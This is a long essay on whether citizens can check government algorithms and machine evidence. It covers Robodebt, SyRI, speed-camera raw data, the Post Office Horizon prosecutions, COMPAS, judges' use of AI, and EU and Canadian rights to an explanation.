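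An intermediary like Civio differs from an official tester because no agency appointed it, it gains nothing by confirming that BOSCO works, and any other group could repeat what it did. It is more like the party observers at a paper count than the institute that approved Germany's voting machines. But the conditions that the Tribunal Supremo suggested could remove this advantage. If Civio had to keep the code confidential, it could report that BOSCO mishandles widows' applications, but nobody else could confirm it, and citizens would have to trust the report as they would any other expert audit.

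Published code can also be incomplete without the public knowing. France released the program that calculates its income tax in 2016. The computer scientists Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko tried to use it for *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) and found that the tax authority had held back one part for security reasons. Without that part, nobody could reproduce a real tax bill. The researchers managed it only after the authority cooperated with them.

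The greatest limit on intermediaries is probably their capacity. Civio's BOSCO case took seven years, and Civio had six other court cases open in 2025. It has to choose what to investigate, so a program that affects a few hundred people in one town may never get anyone's attention. Intermediaries can check a prominent program with written rules on citizens' behalf, but a government can't assume that one will.

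### Robodebt: an error that people could prove

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation so simple that many people could refute it with old payslips. It still ran from 2015 to 2019.

Australians on unemployment benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depended on the amount. Under Robodebt, the government compared these reports with annual earnings from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply details for each fortnight, it spread the annual earnings evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

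Suppose someone earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13:

| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She correctly reported that she earned nothing while on benefits, but the government now believes that she hid A$1,000 every fortnight. At around that time, the main unemployment payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore have reduced her payment by

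0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60

which was nearly all of it for a single person. Over 13 fortnights, this creates a debt of A$6,793.80, and she owes none of it.

The tax office's figure is right, and so is the division. The mistake is to assume that she earned the same amount all year. She can see this without technical training because she knows when she lost her job.

Many people did see it, and complaints filled the newspapers by early 2017. There were several reasons why this didn't stop the scheme:

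- **People didn't always know what to check.** The early letters asked them to confirm their annual earnings, which were often correct, and didn't make clear that the government would average them.
- **They had to prove their innocence.** The government treated the averaged figure as true unless they could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before.
- **A successful appeal helped only one person.** From March 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher authority, and it didn't change its method. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other people couldn't cite them.

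The later Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging in this way would be unlawful. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato. Two years later, the judge who approved a settlement with other recipients put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

Because the same error affected so many cases, it was easy to expose, but the department had no duty to re-examine similar cases once someone had proved it. Publishing the source code would have made hardly any difference, since journalists had already explained the method. Ordinary citizens can check whether a decision is wrong, but they also need an authority that will halt the program when enough of them have shown that it is making errors.

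### When nobody wrote the rule

Civio could compare BOSCO with a decree, and Carney could compare averaging with the benefits law, but a machine-learned model has no such text to compare it with. A simple fraud model might add 0.8 points if a claimant has moved house in the past year and 0.3 for each child. If the agency publishes these numbers, a claimant can add up her score and check that the agency calculated it correctly. But she can't look up whether 0.8 is right, because no law sets how much suspicion moving house should add. The number came from past cases, and it may reflect whom the agency investigated as much as who committed fraud.

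With larger models, people cannot even add up the score themselves. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and published their findings in 2023. The model used 500 decision trees to combine 315 pieces of information about each person. The reporters changed one characteristic at a time and found that the model rated some groups, such as people who struggled with Dutch, as riskier. Like the analysis of the French fraud scores, this finding is about the model and not about any one recipient.

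A skilled intermediary can check a learned model less thoroughly than written rules, and needs more than the code to do so. The training data and the outcomes of past investigations matter more than the program, but an agency can rarely publish them in full because they describe real people.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld, with conditions, a law that let authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. If disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a legally protected secret, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. It must decide any appeal without relying solely on the algorithm. It must also understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, clearly and in detail, how the algorithm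 handled their case. The Council concluded that no authority may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This is much narrower than a ban on machine learning in government, though people sometimes read it as one. Developers usually stop a model from changing once they have trained and tested it, so it doesn't revise its rules while in use. The duty to explain each case in detail is probably the stricter limit for a model like Rotterdam's. Both limits apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an agency can argue that they don't apply if an official signs off on the score.

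These conditions protect the person affected, but in April 2020 the Council went further in a case about university admissions. French law let rejected applicants ask how a university had assessed them, but a student union had been unable to get the universities' algorithms. The Council ruled that after each admissions round, universities must publish the criteria they used and say how far they relied on algorithms. Any citizen can then examine the criteria, while applicants' files stay private.

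The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, came closer to the German standard in April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers, and it sent some to distant provinces they hadn't asked for while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The court didn't object to automating the task, but held that an algorithm must be "knowable", including who made it, how it was made, how it decides, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. In another ruling that December, the court added that companies can't plead confidentiality, since they accept the need for transparency when they supply tools for the exercise of public power.

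The Italian court required an explanation of the algorithm's rule in plain language, while the Spanish court required access to the code itself. Public examinability seems to need both, because citizens can only use the explanation, but someone has to compare it with the code to find out whether it is accurate. Taken literally, the Italian requirement would also exclude any model that nobody can restate as a rule. The court didn't have to address that consequence because the teachers' algorithm applied written criteria.

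### Secrecy, fraud and gaming

Agencies usually resist demands for disclosure most strongly when they are looking for fraud. SyRI ("system risk indication"), a Dutch system, combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to identify people who might be cheating. The government published neither the risk model nor the indicators, because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. It also didn't tell people when SyRI had flagged them.

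Several civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges agreed that fighting fraud is important and that the state may use new technology to do it, but they found the system too opaque for anyone to verify. The claimants believed it used deep learning, the government said it only compared data, and the judges couldn't establish who was right. They also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and that nobody could check whether it was biased against the people who lived there. The government didn't appeal.

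The court objected that the law kept the indicators secret without enough safeguards to compensate, such as an independent review before each project. It did not order the government to publish them, and a better-supervised system could perhaps have kept some of its secrets. Such supervision would satisfy the court's demand for verification, but experts would do the auditing and residents still could not check the system themselves.

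How much secrecy an agency needs depends on what it would otherwise reveal. If a model flags people who submit their forms at night, cheats who learn this will submit them during the day, and the indicator will stop working. But people can't easily change their age, their number of children or their neighbourhood, so publishing that a model uses these gives cheats little help. The public also has most reason to know about these criteria, because they are the most likely to lead to discrimination. The risk of cheating can therefore justify withholding particular indicators, but it is a poor reason to withhold the whole list.

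The objection is also weaker for models that are no longer in use. The French welfare agency refused to give the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net its current fraud model but released versions it no longer used. Old versions can reveal a pattern of discrimination, but people the current model flags may have to wait years to learn whether it discriminates.

An agency can also choose some cases by lot, which needs no secrecy. Suppose it can investigate 1,000 claims a year, and that fraud occurs in 2 percent of all claims and 8 percent of those its model flags. If it investigates only flagged claims, it finds about 80 cases of fraud. If it investigates 800 flagged claims and 200 drawn at random from all claims, it finds about 64 in the first group and 4 in the second. That is 12 fewer in total, but nobody can arrange to avoid the draw. The agency can also use the random cases to estimate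 how common fraud is among people the model would have cleared, though with only about four finds a year the estimate would stay rough for some time.

### Public registers of algorithms

People can't ask for a program's code if they don't know the program exists, so Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020. The Netherlands started a national register in December 2022. An entry typically gives a program's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses, the office responsible for it and people's role in the decision. Some entries link to the code, but most don't contain enough detail to recalculate a result. A benefit claimant could learn from a register that a program had assessed her and whom to ask about it, but she usually couldn't check whether the result was correct.

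Even this information is often missing. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5 percent were in the national register. The same year, the British government required central departments to publish such records under its own standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that there were 33 records by January 2025, which it considered too few to build public trust.

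Brookings found gaps in the much longer American inventory too. Civio and its allies want a mandatory national register in Spain, but the British experience suggests that making it mandatory would help only if someone enforced it.

A reader can't judge how complete a register is, because a missing entry looks the same as a program that doesn't exist. It took an official audit to reveal the gaps in the Dutch register. The French duty to tell people when an algorithm has made a decision about them could make such gaps easier to find. If each notice also gave the program's register number, anyone who received one could look it up and report a missing entry.

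## Courts: machine evidence, risk scores and drafted judgments

In June 2016 a speed camera in Friedrichsthal, in the German state of Saarland, recorded a driver going 27 km/h over the limit, and the authorities fined him €100. He admitted driving but wanted the measurement checked. The expert he hired reported that it couldn't be checked, even approximately. The camera, a Traffistar S 350 made by Jenoptik, bounces laser pulses off a car and calculates its speed from the changing distance. It then discards most of the data behind the result.

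The local court refused to order an expert report, and the appeal court let the fine stand. German judges may rely on a reading from an officially approved device unless the accused can point to specific signs of an error. The driver argued that he could not find such signs because the data most likely to contain them no longer existed. Saarland's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, 2019) agreed with him and overturned both decisions.

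### 21,121 test measurements

The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, the measurement institute that had tested the Nedap voting machines, had also approved the camera. Its expert told the court that 21,121 measurements at two reference sites had confirmed that the camera's errors stayed within the legal limits. The institute added that the camera can measure each car a hundred times or more and gives a reading only if the measurements agree. Stored data would at best show whether the camera had done a simple calculation correctly, and the approval tests had already established that it did.

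This is strong evidence. If none of 21,121 measurements fell outside the limits, and road conditions resemble those at the test sites, the true rate of bad readings is very probably below 1 in 7,000, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of tests. That would still allow up to about 140 bad readings in a million.

The other two experts doubted that road conditions always resemble the test sites. Johannes Priester, an engineer, said that new sources of interference could appear after approval, for instance from other technical systems that keep changing. Andreas Schütze, a professor of measurement technology, said that unforeseen conditions could cause gross errors. Both thought an expert with the raw data could detect such errors without knowing Jenoptik's secret algorithm, by building his own model from several sets of measurements. German law lets a driver have the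 camera inspected afterwards, but they considered this no substitute because the inspection happens at a different time and under different conditions.

Earlier versions of the software had stored the time and position of the first and last measuring points, and experts had used them to estimate the speed. The institute considered these estimates worthless. It told the court that the newest version no longer stored the times, so nobody could make such estimates.

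The judges accepted that the institute had tested the camera carefully and that the great majority of readings are right. But they held that a fair trial includes an effective defence, and that the defence must be able to search for unknown reasons to doubt the evidence, not just raise the obvious ones. They said nobody would let a laboratory destroy a blood sample straight after analysing it just because such analyses are nearly always correct. Jenoptik could easily have stored the data, and experts could have used them to look for errors, so the courts could not convict the driver on the reading.

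The judges also cited the 2009 voting-machine ruling. They acknowledged that it rests mainly on the principle that elections are public, but said it also rests on the rule of law. They concluded that if a technical process produces evidence against someone, it must in principle be possible to follow that process and to examine it independently of the state. So a German court has already applied part of the voting-machine ruling outside elections, in a case about a fairly small fine.

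The driver still gained much less than a voter, who can read a paper ballot herself. He gained only the chance to hire someone who can build a mathematical model of a laser camera. The checks he can make himself are weak. He can see whether the photograph shows his car or, as the president of Saarland's appeal court suggested, look at his speedometer right after the flash. The ruling therefore protects the accused's ability to contest a reading through an expert audit. The accused can at least choose the expert, which is better than relying on an official institute, but the expert's report may well cost more than €100.

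### Why other German courts disagreed

The ruling binds only the courts of Saarland. The city of Oberhausen, in another state, said it would keep following its own appeal court, which had expressly denied that cameras must store raw data (Stadt Oberhausen). A local court in the same state, in a case about the same camera model, called the Saarland requirements excessive, fined a driver €160 and banned him from driving for a month. The Verfassungsgerichtshof Nordrhein-Westfalen (2025) dismissed his complaint without reaching the question of raw data, because he hadn't shown that he had properly objected to the evidence at his trial.

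The Federal Constitutional Court, or Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023), came closer to answering it that June. A driver fined €105 had argued that authorities may use only cameras that keep their raw data. The court had held in 2020 that defendants can ask for relevant information the authorities have, even if it isn't in the case file. It now found the driver's complaint inadmissible because he went further, demanding that authorities retain or create evidence, without adequately explaining why the constitution should require this. The judges noted that appeal courts had almost unanimously rejected such a duty, but did not rule it out themselves.

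The distinction between existing and missing data is awkward because a manufacturer can spare the authorities a disclosure dispute by making a camera that stores less. The Bundesverfassungsgericht left some room for a challenge on this ground by observing that the driver had offered no facts suggesting that the state had arbitrarily impaired his defence. A future complainant might cite what the institute said in Saarland about why the times had disappeared.

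Where data exist, courts still have to decide which are relevant. The Verfassungsgerichtshof Rheinland-Pfalz (2022) held that a driver may see the camera's repair and maintenance records, including those for work done after his measurement, up to the date when its calibration expires. But it denied him the traffic statistics file, because a camera that rejects many measurements may simply have good quality control.

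The measurement institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, defends that view in *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* (2023). It compares a speed camera to a petrol pump, where the amounts other customers bought can't show whether your own bill is right. It argues that if additional data could reveal a bad reading, the camera itself could use that data to reject the reading. This works for errors the designers foresaw, but an outside expert is most useful for errors they didn't foresee, because the expert doesn't share their assumptions.

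The camera in the 2023 federal case was a Leivtec XV3. The institute had approved it, and courts accepted its readings. After the driver lost his appeal, tests found that it could measure wrongly, and in 2021 the manufacturer asked authorities to stop using it. His lawyer told the Constitutional Court that finding the errors had taken very elaborate tests, and that experts thought raw data would have exposed them earlier. Without that data, nobody can find out whether the driver's reading was wrong.

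### The Post Office cases and the presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly, even if no official body has tested it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing this rule, summarises it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it must prove that it worked.

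The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters make up the shortfall, and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted hundreds of people based on false figures. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could make Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions at once.

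Some sub-postmasters had noticed the errors themselves. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, said she watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen while she followed the helpline's instructions. She needed no technical training to see that something was wrong, but she had no way to prove it, and she later pleaded guilty to false accounting.

At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a computer scientist gave evidence for the defence, which is the kind of help the Saarland court wanted for the accused. But he had only limited access to Horizon's data and could mostly just suggest what might have gone wrong. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021 and found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults.

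A rebuttable presumption is therefore of little use to a defendant who can't get the evidence to rebut it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A right to existing data, like the German one, would have covered Horizon's records. But English prosecutors already had a duty of disclosure, and it wasn't enough, so the right also needs someone to enforce it.

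Reform has been slow. Until 2000, section 69 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing the rule back, so that prosecutors would have to give a "reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The legal charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), supported such requirements and thought AI and deepfakes made them more urgent. But when the Lords returned to the bill in March, one peer complained that it still left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial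 legal presumption on computer evidence*.

Bringing back section 69 might not achieve much by itself. It required an assurance that the computer worked, and an honest but mistaken witness can give one. In the early 1990s the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. Post Office branches used an earlier accounting program, Capture, in the 1990s, when section 69 was in force, and convictions based on it are now in dispute too. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that an influential group saw a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. The defence also needs the records and the list of known faults.

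The Ministry of Justice wants to confine any reform to evidence that software generates, leaving out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Excluding text messages seems sensible, but a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor, much as a speed camera does, so on this definition the reform might not help someone in the Saarland driver's position.

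PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of British academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny instead, with the lowest for devices that follow fixed rules and the highest for AI that deals in probabilities. The burden would be on the prosecution. The proposal fits machine-learned models better, because a face-matching program, for example, can be "working properly" and still pick out the wrong man. The court would need to know how often that happens with photographs of similar quality.

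### Loomis and the secret risk score

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. One of the judge's reasons was that COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, had rated him a high risk to the community. Its maker, then called Northpointe, treats how the program weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't challenge the accuracy of the information used to sentence him.

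The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in State v. Loomis in 2016. It reasoned that the score came from his own answers and his public criminal record, and that he could check whether the report listed these correctly. It also held that a score may not determine a sentence, and that reports must warn judges of COMPAS's limitations, including its secrecy and studies suggesting that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, a claim nobody can test.

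Checking the inputs helps only if the defendant can also find out how much each one counts. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016. He had noticed that an official had answered one of the COMPAS questions about him wrongly, but he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score because the weights were secret.

Outsiders have been able to study COMPAS as a whole. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests, an analysis that anyone with the records can repeat. In 2016 it reported that among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings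 can be true if one group is arrested more often than the other.

### A risk score that fits on an index card

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues used the same Florida data to produce a model that anyone can apply by hand. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

1. If he is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
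3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program found these rules by searching for the short list that best fitted the data, so this is a machine-learned model even though it reads like a written rule. It gets about two-thirds of cases right, roughly as many as COMPAS. Similarly, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of prior convictions was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. On these data, secrecy does not seem to have improved accuracy.

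With the list, Rodríguez could have seen at once whether a wrong answer mattered. A defendant can also see what he might object to. The list predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age or a man of 21 with no record. Loomis had also objected to COMPAS's use of gender, which the court accepted because it made the score more accurate. The list makes the use of gender visible to everyone, including people who would never read a statistical study.

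Later work has weakened the comparison somewhat. The economist Matias Barenstein showed in 2019 that a mistake ProPublica made in assembling its two-year data had raised the share of people arrested again from about 36 percent to 45 percent. Predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right 55 percent of the time in the faulty data but 64 percent in the corrected data, so accuracy figures from the faulty data are weak evidence of how useful either model would be in a courtroom. The list also gives only a yes or no, while COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10. Both predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

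Scientists at the company that makes COMPAS also objected that critics had exaggerated its complexity. Its questionnaire has more than a hundred items, but they said the score for general reoffending uses only a few of them. If so, the objection helps Loomis's case, because the main obstacle to defendants understanding the score is a secret formula that the company could publish at any time.

A published list would let any citizen read the rule and let defendants check, without expert help, how a court applied it. But the list is wrong about one defendant in three, and a person who follows every step still can't tell whether it is wrong about him.

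### When AI drafts the judgment

Unlike software vendors, judges have a duty to publish reasons. In September 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, stated in a decision on document disclosure that he had used AI to summarise the papers. He said he had checked the summaries, had not used AI for legal research, and had made the decision himself. The guidance for judges in England and Wales did not require him to disclose his use of AI. Its October 2025 version treats summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, advises against using it for legal research or analysis, and holds judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

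Other courts have set different limits on the use of AI. Interim guidance for American federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and calls for users to verify its output. That same month, the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's lower courts from using AI to reach findings or judgments. Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges draft with AI and decide whether to mention it in the ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for monitoring and possible audits.

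Most failures so far came to light because somebody read the text. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings with serious errors. Neals's opinion contained invented quotations, and Wingate's order named parties who weren't in the case. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. That October an appeal court in Argentina annulled a robbery conviction because the judge had left in the ruling a chatbot's note that the passage was ready to copy and paste.

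In these cases, written reasons worked as a check even though AI had helped to write them. People without legal training could spot some of the errors. Anyone involved in Wingate's case could see that the order named the wrong people, and where judgments are free online, a layperson can look up whether a cited case exists. But it takes a lawyer to notice that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for.

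A decision can be correct even if it cites fake rulings. A trial judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh cited rulings that an AI tool had made up, and the state's high court let his order stand because it thought he had applied the law correctly. When the dispute reached India's Supreme Court in early 2026, the judges there were much harsher and suggested that relying on invented rulings was misconduct. The high court's position is defensible only if the purpose of giving reasons is just to justify the outcome, and not also to show that a judge worked through the case.

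Language models make the second purpose harder to achieve. Someone can ask a model for reasons to dismiss a claim and then for reasons to allow it, and get two fluent drafts. A reader who sees only one can check whether its argument holds up, but not whether the judge weighed anything before signing. This problem is not entirely new, since law clerks have drafted opinions for judges for generations, and it is doubtful whether people's stated reasons were ever their real ones either. But a judge can question a clerk about the draft. Judges who write for themselves sometimes change the outcome they had in mind because they find they can't justify it, and a model that will argue for any outcome removes that obstacle.

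Written reasons therefore still let the public check whether a decision can be justified, but provide much less evidence of who made it. Brazil's automatic records would help show who made it if parties could see them. A judge could also write down the outcome and the main grounds before opening the program, so that an appeal court could compare them with the finished text. Neither measure would help much if courts used AI to produce far more rulings than anyone has time to read.

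### Who picked the judge?

Poland has had a long dispute over how judges are assigned to cases, a step that comes before all of these. Since 2018 a Ministry of Justice program has drawn judges at random, taking their workload into account. The justice minister at the time, Zbigniew Ziobro, was also the country's chief prosecutor, so critics worried that someone could steer sensitive cases to friendly judges. ePaństwo, a Polish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the algorithm. The ministry refused, treating it as technical material rather than public information. In April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that it was public information, and the ministry released a description of the algorithm later that year.

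The description lets citizens see how the draw is supposed to work, such as how workload affects a judge's chances. Like the description of BOSCO, it can't show that the program works as intended, or that nobody repeated a draw until it picked the judge they wanted. A defendant learns only which judge he got, and he can't tell from that whether the draw was fair, because a fair draw could have picked any judge.

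Biased case assignment is easier to notice over many cases than in one. If a court has ten judges who are equally likely to be assigned each case, and a citizen names in advance the one she suspects of being a favourite, the probability that this judge gets at least four of the next five politically sensitive cases is about 0.05 percent. To check this, she needs a list of assignments and school mathematics, but not the source code. However, no pattern will form if only one case matters to the government.

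Officials could make a single draw checkable the way some election auditors do, by publishing the program and the list of eligible judges, and by rolling dice in public for the starting number. In a small court, they could pull a name out of a box.

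## The right to an explanation and how it differs from a check

A person affected by a program's decision may have a right to ask how the program reached it, even when nobody publishes the program or its data. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet for its reasons, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

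In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had told the woman (CK in the court papers) too little. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had been told enough, although the company had added nothing since. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what an explanation has to contain and whether CK must be able to tell if it is true.

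### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent or authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A benefits office would more often rely on a law, and then the legislature chooses the safeguards, which only have to be "suitable".

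Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision of this kind, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that it does.

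An organisation could once avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. That person needed the training and authority to depart from the software's proposal, so a signature alone was not enough. But *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, reports a widespread view that the duties did not apply if a person reviewed each case, even if automation bias influenced that person.

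The CJEU's 2023 Schufa ruling made this harder because it covers any score on which a third party "draws strongly" to decide whether to sign a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. CK could therefore question the company that had calculated her score, which knew much more about it than the phone operator did. The same reasoning would probably cover a fraud score that one public body calculates and another acts on. It is less clear whether it would cover a score that a single office both produces and uses.

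### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held that a person can demand a concise, intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complicated the calculation was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

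An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more, including her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have had to give her a list of other people's scores, calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether all this was accurate. If the formula reproduced those scores, it was probably the one the company used.

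The CJEU did not adopt this list, but it required an account of the rules "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the law. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one that lost her the contract. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK herself to check whether it was accurate. The CJEU did not require this, though the Vienna court had warned that any company could otherwise get away with giving incorrect information.

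A company cannot refuse to give any information just by citing trade secrets. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This is a safeguard, but a judge or an official may be the only outsider who sees the formula. Governments can also restrict the right by law where that is necessary and proportionate.

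### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mostly treats AI systems as products that have to be safe. The European Parliament added a right to an explanation late in the negotiations, and Wendehorst and Dorffner note that neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's version contained one. This right, in Article 86, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, such as assessing claims for public benefits and certain uses in policing, asylum and the courts.

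The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the current text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The article has no separate exception for trade secrets, though other EU or national laws may create one. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone the GDPR fully covers has to rely on the GDPR.

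The right still applies when a human makes the decision. The explanatory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* requires only that the decision be based "mainly" on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner would extend the right to any use that by its nature could substantially influence the outcome. However, the Act lets a developer keep a system out of the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, and they think Article 86 then doesn't apply. An office that uses a high-risk system can't avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it relied on the system only slightly.

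The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, so Article 86 would probably not help the Danish benefit recipients or the Spanish households that BOSCO turned down. The GDPR does not exclude such software.

### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That July, the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the core rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, obligations that the Omnibus doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. Formally, people have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026.

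It is less certain that anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the sections the EU postponed include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. She could add that the EU postponed the other rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that an office can explain a decision without either.

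The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. For a high-risk system put into service before the postponed rules take effect, the Act binds developers and users only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system in use today, at least for now. If a welfare office's current model rejects a claim, the claimant might have to wait until 2030 for an explanation under Article 86.

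Until then she would depend on the GDPR, which the Commission has proposed amending in another part of the Omnibus package. In its overview *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German consultancy usd expects agreement on that part in the first half of 2027.

### Canada: explanations without a request

Canada's federal government has had rules on automated decisions since 2019, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They cover any technology, including rule-based systems, that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision about a person. A decision is therefore covered even if an official is involved in it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of such a decision, so the rules would probably cover a model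 that selects households for fraud checks.

Europeans have to ask for an explanation, but many Canadians should get one automatically. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department must assess each system's likely impact before using it. Depending on the result, it must publish a general explanation of common outcomes or give a plain-language explanation to everyone it refuses a benefit or service. It must also tell people how they can challenge the decision. For the most serious decisions, a person must have the final say. If a department uses a company's proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it, and to let outsiders test it, for an audit, investigation or court case.

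The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make systems more transparent and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

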